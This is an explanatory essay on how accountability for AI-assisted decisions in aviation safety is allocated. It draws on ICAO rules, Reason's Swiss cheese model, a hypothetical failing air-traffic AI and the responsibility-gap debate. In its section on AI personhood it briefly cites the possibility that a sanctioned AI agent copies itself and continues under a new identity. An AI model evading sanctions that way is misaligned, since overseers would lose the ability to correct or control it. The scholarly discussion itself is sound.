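# Shared Responsibility Between People and AI Systems, and the Accountability of Organisations and Their Staff

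## What "shared responsibility" and "accountability" mean

In aviation safety, shared responsibility between people and AI systems means that people and software each do part of the work of keeping an operation safe, while the organisation and its staff answer for the result. The idea responds to a problem that hospitals, banks, carmakers and public authorities also face. When a decision causes harm, somebody has to answer for it, whether an AI system made the decision, recommended it or influenced it through the information it gave. Aviation is a good place to study this problem because international standards already require airlines and air traffic centres to put in writing who answers for safety.

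*The Role of Safety Management Systems* (Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry, 2026) recommends that organisations emphasise "shared responsibility between humans and AI systems" and reinforce that "accountability ultimately resides with the organisation and its personnel". It cites a 1997 book on organisational accidents by the psychologist James Reason in support. The paper analyses safety literature, regulations and published industry practice but contains no experiment, so it does not test this recommendation.

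Its two halves seem at first to conflict. In everyday English, "responsible" and "accountable" mean nearly the same thing, and anyone who shares responsibility for a mistake can expect to share the blame. If software shares responsibility, people ought to bear less of the blame, and if they still bear all of it, it is hard to see what the software shares. On the next page, Ziakkas and colleagues recommend a framework called FAIR³ (functionality, authority, information, responsibility and resilience), under which authority and responsibility must stay with human operators and accountable management, however sophisticated the AI. This seems to contradict the previous page, where responsibility is shared with AI, and the paper defines neither responsibility nor accountability.

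The surrounding paragraph raises the concern that staff will hesitate to challenge an automated system, or will not report its odd behaviour because they take it for a technical fault that isn't their concern. On that reading, "shared responsibility" is mainly a reminder to staff that the system's behaviour is their concern too. That is sensible advice, but a controller or pilot could also take the phrase to mean that the software will bear some of the consequences. Anyone who puts it on a training slide needs to know which way the audience will understand it.

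### Where the standards draw the line

The recommendation concerns safety promotion, one of the four components of a safety management system, an organisation's formal arrangements for managing safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out the components in Annex 19 to its founding convention. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the current text, which has applied since 26 November 2026. Safety policy covers management's commitment, the allocation of accountability, the appointment of key safety staff, emergency planning and documentation. Risk management involves identifying hazards, then assessing and controlling the resulting risks. Assurance involves checking whether the controls work, managing change and improving the system over time. Promotion covers training, education and safety communication.

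Accountability is therefore part of the first component, and training is part of the fourth. A course can teach staff who answers for what, but the organisation must already have decided this in its safety policy.

A note at the head of the annex's second appendix defines an accountability as an "obligation" that "may not be delegated", and responsibilities as "functions and activities that may be delegated". The appendix requires each organisation to identify an accountable executive, who is accountable for implementing and maintaining an effective safety management system. The organisation must also appoint a safety manager, who is responsible for the same work. The executive can delegate the work but still has to answer if the system fails.

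The note has less authority than its wording suggests. ICAO explains in the annex's foreword that notes give information and are not part of the Standards, the provisions to which states undertake to conform. The Standards require an organisation to define lines of accountability throughout its structure, including direct accountability for senior management, and to identify the responsibilities of managers and employees, but they leave the difference between the two terms to the note. Safety guidance does not always keep to that difference either. SM ICG, an international group of aviation regulators, says a safety manager should never be "delegated accountability" for safety performance, then warns that accountable executives cannot delegate "these responsibilities".

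Still, the distinction allows the 2026 recommendation to be read without contradiction. Responsibility, in the sense of a function, can be passed to a machine, but accountability cannot be passed to anyone. This reading goes slightly beyond the ICAO text, because the appendix mentions only managers and employees as holders of responsibilities and does not consider software. It also does not resolve the problem in the FAIR³ passage, where "responsibility" must mean more than a function, because otherwise an organisation could not give the AI anything to do.

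### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four meanings of the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", adapting a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The actor can be an AI system, an individual person or an institution.

| Sense | What it means | Can software have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The actor is a cause of the event | Yes |
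| Role-responsibility | The actor's role carries tasks, moral duties or legal duties | Tasks, yes; duties, no |
| Legal responsibility (liability) | The actor is liable to punishment or to pay compensation | Not under any present legal system |
| Moral responsibility | The actor is the author of the event, and may deserve blame for it | No, on the dominant view, though philosophers dispute it |

Few people dispute that AI systems can be responsible for causing things or for carrying out tasks, since software has effects and engineers assign it jobs. The answers about legal and moral responsibility need an argument. Porter and colleagues point out that AI systems are not legal persons anywhere, and that most legal scholars want to keep it that way. But companies are legal persons without being human, so legislators could in principle give AI systems that status too. Philosophers who deny that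 AI systems can be morally responsible give different reasons, including that the systems lack consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues base their argument on the premise that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does.

"Responsibility" on its own best fits the ICAO sense of a function that one party can pass to another. The other senses need their adjectives, because most of the problems come from switching between senses.

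### An air traffic example

A scenario from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, shows how much the senses of these terms can differ. In *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, Berlenga (2025) presented it to 231 aviation professionals. It is set in 2035, in a control centre that handles a large part of the upper airspace over Germany. Two human controllers used to work each sector as a pair, but an AI system, the Digital Executive, now takes one of the two places. It detects conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close, and resolves them automatically, using speech synthesis and recognition to talk to aircraft and other controllers. A person, the Human Planner, coordinates traffic into and out of the sector.

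One day the Digital Executive fails and two aircraft lose separation, meaning they come closer together than the rules allow. Nobody is harmed, but the centre still has to report and investigate the event. ICAO calls this an incident, an occurrence short of an accident that affects or could affect safety. Berlenga asked separately who should be held responsible and who should be held accountable, and the distribution of answers differed between the two questions.

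**Causal responsibility.** Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the event, and the set would not have been enough without it. Here the set might contain two aircraft on converging paths, the Digital Executive's failure to separate them, and the absence of any other intervention in time. Without that failure, the other conditions would not have been enough, so the software is a cause.

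But it is one of several causes, and the test does not rank them. The centre's decision to put the system into service may also pass the test, as may a design decision at the developer or the Human Planner's acceptance of one of the aircraft into the sector. Porter and colleagues describe a similar chain of causes in an invented collision between a crewless cargo ship and a crewed vessel. The ship's AI fails to classify an obstacle because its cameras are caked in salt, and the cameras are caked in salt because the owner neglected their maintenance. The manufacturer had also judged the collision-avoidance system safe to install. Investigators who looked only at the AI's failure would learn very little about how to prevent another collision.

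**Role-responsibility.** The Digital Executive was supposed to detect and resolve conflicts, and it did not. The Human Planner's task was coordination, and nothing in the scenario gives the planner the job of checking the Digital Executive's work. This matters because an investigator could easily assume afterwards that the human was there to catch the machine's mistakes.

Even if the centre had assigned that job, the assignment might not have been fair. Porter and colleagues offer four criteria for a fair assignment: it should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. This assignment could fail the third criterion, and perhaps the fourth, because the planner must coordinate traffic across the sector's boundaries while second-guessing a fast and usually correct machine. Automation bias, the tendency to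 follow automated advice or to miss what the automation misses without adequate checking, makes the job harder. Ziakkas and colleagues list it among the hazards of AI, and propose training and firmer operating procedures against it.

**Legal responsibility.** The main route to civil liability in common-law countries is negligence. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A claim over the two aircraft fails because there was no harm. Porter and colleagues treat actual harm as a condition of all liability. That seems too broad, since their own ship case mentions an offence committed simply by failing to comply with the rules for preventing collisions at sea. Legal duties also exist before anything goes wrong, so the centre may have breached one even if no victim can sue. If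 the aircraft had collided, claimants might have sued the centre, the developer or an individual, but not the Digital Executive, because no court could order it to pay.

**Moral responsibility.** Porter and colleagues distinguish being the author of an event from deserving blame for it. An actor is the author of an event if they caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They deserve blame if they also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. A planner who received no warning and could not step in is not the author of the lost separation. A planner who saw the two aircraft converging, had time to raise the alarm and kept quiet may well be its author. A manager who put the Digital Executive into service knowing that it had missed conflicts in trials may well be too. The lucky outcome does not excuse that manager,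 because the decision was reckless whether or not anyone was harmed.

ICAO's accountability matches none of the four exactly. What Porter and colleagues call moral accountability has the closest name, but it means deserving blame after the fact. ICAO's accountability exists before the event and does not depend on fault. The centre has to answer for the lost separation, explain it and put right what allowed it, even if nobody there did anything wrong.

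### Whose accountability, and shared with whom

The phrase "the organisation and its personnel" leaves open who answers for what. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), places "ultimate responsibility" on human operators, including pilots, controllers and maintenance staff. ICAO puts more emphasis on lines of accountability that run up to senior management. The associations also say that people who answer for the outcome of an AI-assisted decision must keep a matching degree of control over the system, understanding of it and authority over it. The Human Planner, who works beside a machine that carries out its own solutions, may have nothing like that control, so by the associations' own condition it would be wrong to make the planner answer for the machine's failure.

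ECA and IFALPA also object to sharing decisions with AI. They expect it to blur who is responsible or liable, and they fear that people will then try to avoid liability instead of looking for the best decision. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a report on a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, records a similar concern about tools that analyse safety data. Participants held that human responsibility and accountability for safety decisions remain unchanged, but warned that AI-supported analysis can make it unclear who is accountable for an output, a recommendation or the action that follows. These positions are compatible because people can remain accountable even when it is harder to tell which person is accountable.

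In the industry, "shared responsibility" can also mean responsibility shared only among people and organisations, not with software. A paper on autonomy in aviation from the standards body ASTM considers responsibility and accountability that aircraft operators might share with manufacturers and others. The ICAO note does not rule this out. A party that may not delegate its accountability need not be the only one accountable, and a developer can have its own obligations alongside those of the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The annex already places obligations on both for aircraft, because it requires safety management systems of the organisations that design and build aircraft, engines and propellers as well as of the airlines that fly them. Its list does not include developers of air traffic control software, although a new provision in the 2025 amendment allows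 states to extend the requirement to any sector they choose. Unless a state does so, the company that built the Digital Executive in the example does not need a safety management system, although the control centre does.

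## Reason's account of how organisations produce accidents

James Reason, whose 1997 book Ziakkas and colleagues cite, became interested in error through a mistake he made at home in the early 1970s. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) retells his story of how a howling cat distracted him from making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. After disasters in the 1980s such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he turned from everyday slips to the organisations in which people make them. He called such disasters organisational accidents, meaning accidents with many causes at several levels of an organisation. *Organizational Accidents Revisited* (Reason, 2016) contrasts these rare events with individual accidents, which harm relatively few people.

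### How the model works

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished two ways people contribute to a disaster. An active failure is an error or violation, usually by a frontline operator such as a pilot, train driver or air traffic controller, that has an immediate bad effect. A latent failure is a decision or action whose bad effects can lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger such as an active failure, a technical fault or unusual conditions. Reason thought latent failures came mostly from people far from the operation in time and place, such as designers, senior decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff.

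Reason later changed "latent failure" to "latent condition" on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who had helped him sketch the first version of the model. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a weakness without being an error. For example, a control centre that buys the best software available still creates a latent condition if the software has a hidden flaw. Finding a latent condition therefore does not show that anyone was at fault.

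The model starts with senior decision makers, who set the organisation's goals and divide its money, equipment, people and time between production and safety. Line managers turn those decisions into staffing, training, schedules and maintenance. These arrangements shape conditions in the workplace, such as time pressure or poor knowledge of the system, which make errors and violations more likely. Reason calls both unsafe acts. When someone commits one, defences such as alarms, physical barriers and checking procedures usually prevent harm. An accident happens only when all of the defences have gaps at once.

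One of Reason's cases is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Managers had pressed the crew to meet a tight docking schedule at Dover. The crew was overworked and understaffed, and the ship left harbour with its bow doors open. It was also nose-down because of an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities. Reason considers each cause of such an accident necessary but not sufficient on its own.

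Reason did not think senior managers were unusually careless. Money spent on production brings fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback, whereas the main sign that safety spending has worked is that nothing happens. A control centre that replaces a controller with software will see the saving in its next accounts but may not find out for years what protection it has lost.

In 1993 Reason added a second path to the model, after studying accident reports such as the one on Challenger. Management decisions can weaken the defences directly, without any unsafe act at the front line. The shuttle's crew did not cause the explosion and could not have prevented it. Latent conditions can therefore do harm by provoking errors, as understaffing and fatigue do, or by leaving lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts.

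Reason took his statistical evidence from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% of them to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing, with the rest external or unknown. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. He does not show his working, but counting only failures to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance problems, gives 8%. If lack of knowledge or training and miscommunication also count as operators' failures, the share rises to about 21%. That is still a minority of the causes, but to reach the lower figure Reason has to assume part of his conclusion, that poor training is the organisation's failure.

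### The Swiss cheese picture and the two approaches to error

Reason's *Human error* (2000), a *BMJ* article for doctors, contains the version that made the model famous. Each defence is like a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice rarely matters, because the next slice usually stops the hazard. Occasionally the holes in every slice line up for a moment and the hazard gets through. Active failures cause some of the holes and latent conditions cause the others.

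Reason uses the picture to argue against what he calls the person approach, which traces accidents to the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of individuals. Its remedies include poster campaigns, extra procedures, retraining and discipline. He prefers the system approach, which assumes that people will make errors even in the best organisations. After an accident, its followers ask how and why the defences failed. In the air traffic example, a manager who took the person approach might send the Human Planner for retraining after the two aircraft lost separation, while one who took the system approach would ask why a single software failure was enough to bring them too close.

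According to Reason, the person approach is appealing because blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying and legally convenient, and because it suits managers to separate a person's unsafe act from any responsibility of the institution. He thinks blaming individuals is usually mistaken, and reports that assessors in aviation maintenance judged about 90% of quality lapses to be blameless. He accepts that a few unsafe acts are outrageous, so the system approach does not excuse everything.

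### Latent conditions in the air traffic example

Berlenga's scenario does not explain why the Digital Executive failed, so the five latent conditions in the table are plausible guesses.

| Possible latent condition | Who could have created it | How it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Training data with few emergencies | Developer | The software handles a rare traffic pattern badly |
| A purchase contract with no requirement for rare conflicts | The centre's managers | The centre accepts a weakness that nobody has measured |
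| One person in each sector instead of two | The centre's senior managers | No colleague is free to notice the problem |
| A software update that nobody tested on local traffic | Developer and centre | A new fault goes straight into operation |
| Unclear authority to override the software | Whoever writes the centre's procedures | The planner sees the conflict but hesitates |

*From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) offers some support for the entries on data and updates. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts on aviation safety, AI or both. Several worried that AI systems would learn mostly from normal operations and so would be poor guides in an emergency. One regulator feared that developers would release new versions before anyone had assessed the ones already in use, and another interviewee pointed out that each round of training can create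 new hazards. These are informed expectations from a small group and do not show how often such problems occur.

Only the last condition in the table contributes to accidents mainly by provoking an error at the front line. The others weaken the centre's defences whatever the planner does, so an investigation that examined only the planner's conduct would probably miss them.

The software fits awkwardly into Reason's scheme. Its failure has to count as a technical fault, because active failures are things that people do. But the Digital Executive also does a controller's job, and Reason observed in 1997 that controllers and pilots, who move traffic and keep it safe, belong to both the productive and the protective parts of a system. When the Digital Executive fails, the centre loses both some of its capacity to move traffic and a safeguard.

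### Why an AI and its human checker are not independent layers

Suppose the centre responds to the incident by giving the Human Planner the extra job of checking the Digital Executive. In the cheese picture, it has added a slice. How much protection this brings depends on how often the planner misses the particular conflicts that the software has already missed:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses, given that the AI has missed)

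Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI misses 1 conflict in 100. A planner who checks the traffic independently misses 5% of those, so both miss 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of all conflicts, or 5 in every 10,000. A planner who relies on the AI, and looks closely only when it raises an alert, misses 60% of them, so both miss 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, or 60 in every 10,000, twelve times as many. To make up for that reliance, the developer would have to cut the AI's miss rate to about 1 in 1,200.

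An ordinary performance check might not reveal the difference. Suppose the planner who relies on the AI still misses 5% of the conflicts the AI catches. Because the AI catches 99 in every 100, this planner's overall miss rate is about 5.6%, barely worse than the independent planner's 5%. The centre would have to test the planner on conflicts the AI misses. Those are rare and hard to collect, so the centre would probably need to simulate them.

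Automation bias pushes a checker towards the higher figure. Shared information can have the same effect. If the AI and the planner both work from faulty radar data, both can miss the same aircraft, however carefully the planner looks.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a crash in May 2016 in which a Tesla with Autopilot on failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system was not designed to identify a crossing truck, and that the car's design had let the driver rely too much on the automation. The driver was supposed to be a second layer of protection when Autopilot missed something, but the automation had weakened that layer.

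Backups can also distort managers' decisions. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) discusses the O-rings that sealed the Challenger's booster rockets. Before the launch, the backup O-ring helped persuade decision makers that the shuttle would survive the cold even if the primary O-ring failed. But the primary's failure led to the backup's failure. Similarly, a centre might accept weaker software because it believes a human will catch the errors.

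Leveson and her co-authors think air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided it into sectors with limited contact between them, and left enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. AI could undo some of that protection if every sector used the same Digital Executive, because a faulty update could affect all of them at once. Human controllers in different sectors are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

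### Is the picture too simple?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises Reason's Swiss cheese model in a 2011 passage quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze. She objects that the model assumes that barriers are independent and that their holes line up partly by chance. She also calls it a new version of the 1931 domino model by the safety writer H. W. Heinrich, in which each event triggers the next.

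The comparison with dominoes is the weaker part of Leveson's criticism. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that the first domino's fall is enough to bring down the whole row, whereas in Reason's model the second barrier normally holds when the first fails. Each barrier's failure is a necessary cause, meaning the accident would not have happened without it. An investigator can therefore use the model to identify what might have prevented an accident, without claiming that anyone could have predicted it.

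Hopkins concedes more on independence. He accepts that barriers often depend on one another, sometimes so closely that one failing makes the rest fail, but he doesn't blame the model for this. That may be fair to Reason, who never claimed that the slices were independent in every case. Still, the picture gives a manager no reason to look for the connections, and a manager who assumed the slices were independent would expect 5 missed conflicts in 10,000 when the real number was 60.

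Leveson treats accidents as failures of control, and Dobbe applies this approach to AI. A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to affect the system, a way to observe the system and a working model of how it behaves. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

These conditions help with accidents in which no part has failed. Suppose the Digital Executive turns an aircraft to resolve a conflict while the planner, whose screen still shows the old route, accepts another aircraft into the same space. Both acted correctly on the information they had, and no slice in Reason's model has an obvious hole. An investigator using the model could call the missing information a latent condition after the accident, but a designer using Dobbe's list would have a better chance of finding it beforehand, by asking whether the planner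 can see what the software is doing. Leveson's approach therefore seems more useful for design, though it is compatible with Reason's, and Hopkins considers the two very similar.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in the context of AI, placing the Swiss cheese model among older models that assume failure is random. They argue that safety depends on how people, technology and organisations interact, and that testing an AI model alone cannot establish it. They also criticise organisations that multiply several small failure probabilities, often supplied by manufacturers, and ignore the risk because the result is tiny.

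Reason's texts do not support Kroll and colleagues' charge that he thought errors were random. In the *BMJ* article he writes that mishaps are "far from being random", because the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. He gives chance a role in whether an unsafe act leads to an accident, but the picture of moving holes that briefly line up makes that role look larger than it is in his argument. Many people also misread the picture. In a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger, summarised by Larouzee and Le Coze, health professionals who were comfortable with the model looked at the diagram without any text. Only half understood that the arrow through the holes led to a possible accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Kroll and colleagues are therefore right to worry about what people learn from the diagram.

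### From cause to accountability

Suppose an investigation of the lost separation found all five latent conditions in the table. Reason's model, like the NESS test, would then count decisions by both the centre and the developer among the causes without ranking them.

The system approach also raises a problem about managers' responsibility. If a controller's error results from conditions that managers created, a manager's error may likewise result from budgets, deadlines and misleading reports. Reason wrote in 1990 that mistaken decisions are inevitable even in the best-run organisations. If such conditions excuse the controller, it is hard to see why they do not also excuse the manager.

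The argument for organisational accountability needs a further premise, such as that those who can change the conditions should answer for them. The centre's managers can change the staffing and clarify who may override the software, while a planner can do neither during a shift. Managers also work under pressure, but their position is only partly like the planner's because they still have choices that the planner lacks. This premise is moral, and accident statistics cannot prove it. Someone could argue instead that those who profit from an activity should answer for its harms, which would place more of the responsibility on the developer and on shareholders.

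*Engineering a Safety Culture*, the chapter on blame and reporting in Reason (1997), argues that effective solutions to human performance problems are mostly a matter for technical managers and regulators, because these solutions concern working conditions. Reason adds that blaming frontline staff deflects blame from the organisation as a whole. His scheme for judging individual acts, part of what he calls a just culture, includes a category of "system-induced" errors. He also rejects a culture without blame, because he thinks a small proportion of unsafe acts, such as sabotage, deserve punishment.

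These arguments explain why an inquiry should not stop at the operator, and they identify people who can improve matters, but they do not establish that those people are obliged to answer for the outcome. ICAO's rules do create that obligation, so they support the principle proposed by Ziakkas and colleagues more firmly than Reason's book does. The principle is also narrower than Reason's argument, since he included regulators among those who can fix the problem.

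### How far back should an inquiry go?

Reason came to doubt whether investigators should keep looking further back for causes. In his 1997 book, he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place (quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze). Young, Shorrock and colleagues report in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (2004) that he developed the point at two conferences in 2003. He said that remote factors explain little about a particular accident and are mostly outside the control of a system's managers. Many systems share them, and the longer an inquiry lasts, the more of them investigators will find. They are also present when nothing goes wrong.

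Young and colleagues extend the argument to the case of a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Bangkok in September 1999. The captain had told the first officer, who was flying, to abandon the landing and climb away. About four seconds later, the captain silently pulled back the thrust levers to land after all. Australian investigators, who used Reason's model, also found deficiencies in the company's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues argue that if the captain's act was irrational, these latent failures are irrelevant.

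That goes too far. Better training for wet runways might have helped the crew stop the aircraft even after the captain's change of mind. Young and colleagues also think the captain was almost certainly tired, and fatigue is one of the workplace conditions that Reason lists. They are right, though, on the more modest point that every organisation has faults, and that a determined investigator will find some whether or not they contributed to the accident.

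Reason recognised this danger from the beginning, writing in 1990 that his account would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only after the event. A centre that uses AI therefore has reason to record known weaknesses in its data, staffing and procedures before anything goes wrong. Hindsight is still useful for prevention, as Hopkins argues, because it lets investigators see what people could not see at the time. But when investigators are assigning blame, hindsight makes the outcome look more foreseeable than it was. Managers deserve protection from that distortion as much as planners do, even when they have to answer for the result.

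Reason's doubts are good grounds for not tracing accountability as far as the market. Commercial pressure affects safe and unsafe organisations alike, and the market cannot be held accountable. But his doubts do not justify stopping at the organisation. A regulator that approves the Digital Executive makes a decision about a particular system, and it could have refused or asked for more trials. Hopkins suggests that investigators concentrate on causes that somebody can control, and by that test the regulator's approval belongs in the inquiry.

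The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the difference. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem in the aircraft. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, but the airliner's version had important differences, which pilots did not know about. A series of fatal accidents followed. Other manufacturers also face commercial pressure, so pressure alone does not explain the accidents. Boeing's decisions explain much more, and so might the regulators' decision to accept its argument.

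Even so, there is a practical reason to keep the organisation fully accountable. It runs the operation every day and can see problems that a regulator cannot, and it would have less reason to look for them if official approval reduced its accountability. The regulator can still be made to answer for its own decisions. One regulator whom Hayes and Skogstad interviewed took a similar view of commercial pressure to approve AI quickly, describing it as a risk that regulators might need to learn to handle.

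## Whether software can bear part of the responsibility

Many people would say that the Digital Executive made a mistake, even though its failure is a technical fault under Reason's model and the US aviation regulator advises against speaking of AI as if it were a person. If the software could deserve blame, it would share the responsibility as well as the work, and the centre's managers might argue that they deserve less blame. That argument works only if software can be morally responsible and blame is a fixed quantity, so that the software's share reduces theirs.

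### What moral responsibility requires

An agent needs control and knowledge to be morally responsible for an event, and Porter and colleagues include both in their test for authorship. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List adds a capacity for moral judgement, meaning the ability to tell right from wrong and act accordingly. A dog that bites has aims of its own but isn't morally responsible, because it lacks this capacity. Many philosophers also ask whether the agent is an appropriate target for blame or punishment. The answers differ between a specialised system such as the Digital Executive and a general-purpose AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and carry out long tasks.

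The Digital Executive has control in a limited sense, because it can turn either of two converging aircraft and nobody makes that choice for it. Porter and colleagues deny that it acts voluntarily, on the grounds that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. That reason seems too broad, because a person's choices may also follow from the state of their brain and their circumstances, and many philosophers don't think that would mean that nobody is responsible.

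A better argument concerns where the software's goals come from. A controller who acted on a desire that somebody had secretly implanted would have a good excuse, and developers give software its goals in a somewhat similar way. List answers a related argument by pointing out that parents shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. But parents cannot write down a child's objectives, test the result on a million simulated cases and start again if they dislike it. The closer a developer comes to that kind of design, the weaker the case that the software controls what it does.

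It is easier to credit software with knowledge. The Digital Executive has the position and course of every aircraft in the sector, probably in more detail than the planner does. A general-purpose agent can also explain why a collision would be terrible and which rules forbid aircraft from flying too close together. Philosophers dispute whether such a system understands its own explanation, but List's condition requires only the information needed to assess the choice, or reasonable access to it.

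The Digital Executive cannot consider whether its goal is a good one, whereas general-purpose agents can discuss moral objections and sometimes refuse requests on moral grounds. List's remark that first-generation AI systems "do not come close" to his conditions therefore fits these agents less well than it fitted the systems of 2021. They still may not respond consistently to moral reasons, since a change of wording or a software update can change their answers. People are inconsistent too, so the agents may differ from them only in degree.

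Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe sanctions that could be used to punish an AI agent, such as cutting off its access to networks or making it pay for its computing. In their view, sanctions can deter other agents, take a faulty agent out of operation and correct its behaviour, whether or not the agents are conscious.

Whether any of this amounts to blame depends on what blame is for. If it is only meant to change behaviour, then retraining the Digital Executive would count as blaming it, and so would repairing a faulty altimeter. If blame is a response to someone's disregard for other people, its target must have been able to care about them, and nobody has shown that software can. It is also unclear which software to punish, because the centre may run the same program in every sector, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent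 under sanction could copy itself and continue under a new identity.

The Digital Executive doesn't qualify, because it lacks moral judgement. General-purpose agents are a less clear case. They come closest to meeting the conditions of knowledge and moral judgement, but control and punishment remain serious obstacles. Porter and colleagues note that language models with access to tools can pursue complex goals over long periods, but this growing independence isn't enough to make them responsible. A system could work alone for a month and still not be the kind of thing that deserves blame.

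### Matthias's responsibility gap

Even if software cannot deserve blame, its behaviour might excuse the people around it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this problem its name. A responsibility gap is a supposed situation in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

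1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
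4. People often cannot supervise the machine either, because it is too fast, knows things they don't, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society is not willing to do without such machines.
6. There will therefore be more and more harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. In another, a robot pet that nobody programmed to gallop learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Matthias argues that such errors are more than defects, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some of them to improve.

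The third step is weaker than it looks. Many AI systems no longer learn once in service, although their behaviour can still be hard to predict. More importantly, people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the particular harm. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child will step into the road. Likewise, a centre whose trials show that the software misses 1 conflict in 100 knows that it will miss some, but not which ones. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors, but moral responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. In a footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, and calls this a different point. For most real systems it is close to the main point, because people still control whether the machine is sold or used.

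His first step also misdescribes the law. Under strict liability, an owner or operator must pay for harm even if they were not at fault, and List suggests it for AI systems that cannot be morally responsible themselves.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007, in a passage that List quotes. Suppose an army sends out a weapon that selects its own targets, and the weapon kills people it should not have. The more autonomous the weapon, the less control its designers and the officer who ordered its use had over the killing. Nobody can punish the machine. Holding the officer responsible anyway would be unfair to the officer, and holding nobody responsible would be unfair to those who may be killed. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons for the foreseeable future.

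In effect, Sparrow accepts most of Matthias's argument but rejects the fifth step, since an army can do without a weapon. The reply about known risks applies here too. An officer who sends the weapon into a crowded town, knowing that it confuses civilians with soldiers, deserves blame for that order. But the reply does not cover cases where the order was reasonable and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Sparrow's argument is strongest in those cases, because the weapon is meant to kill and so the demand that somebody answer for each death is strong.

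### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

List agrees that unpredictability alone does not excuse manufacturers and operators. He thinks people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. In the air traffic example, the regulator, the developer's engineers and the managers who approved the Digital Executive fill these roles, and together they could bear much of the blame.

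But suppose that all of them took proper care and the software still failed. List thinks people may then deserve less blame than seems appropriate to the harm. He uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. Such a gap exists when something that can act, but is not a candidate for moral responsibility, does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, and a normal human being would have been responsible for doing the same thing.

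The last part of this definition makes the gap in aviation smaller than it first appears. A human controller who missed the two aircraft might have been tired, overloaded or misled by the display, and Reason thought it was usually a mistake to blame individuals for such errors. If the controller would not have deserved blame, replacing the controller with software does not remove any. There is a gap only when a human in the same position would have been culpably careless. Some such cases remain, because software can make the same errors as a careless controller without anyone having been careless.

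One can then accept the gap but deny that it does any harm. Munch, whose view Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) discuss in *What's my role?*, suggests that a gap could even be welcome, since it spares people unfair blame and handing decisions to AI can relieve them of a burden. This view has some merit. Finding a culprit when nobody did anything wrong would be unjust, and Matthias himself accepts that society sometimes has to bear the cost of an accident for which no one is at fault. Ryan and colleagues reject leaving the gap alone because they think unclear roles put people at risk of unfair blame and make it harder to learn from mistakes, rather than for the sake of punishment. A gap in blame may therefore be harmless, as long as it is clear who was supposed to do what.

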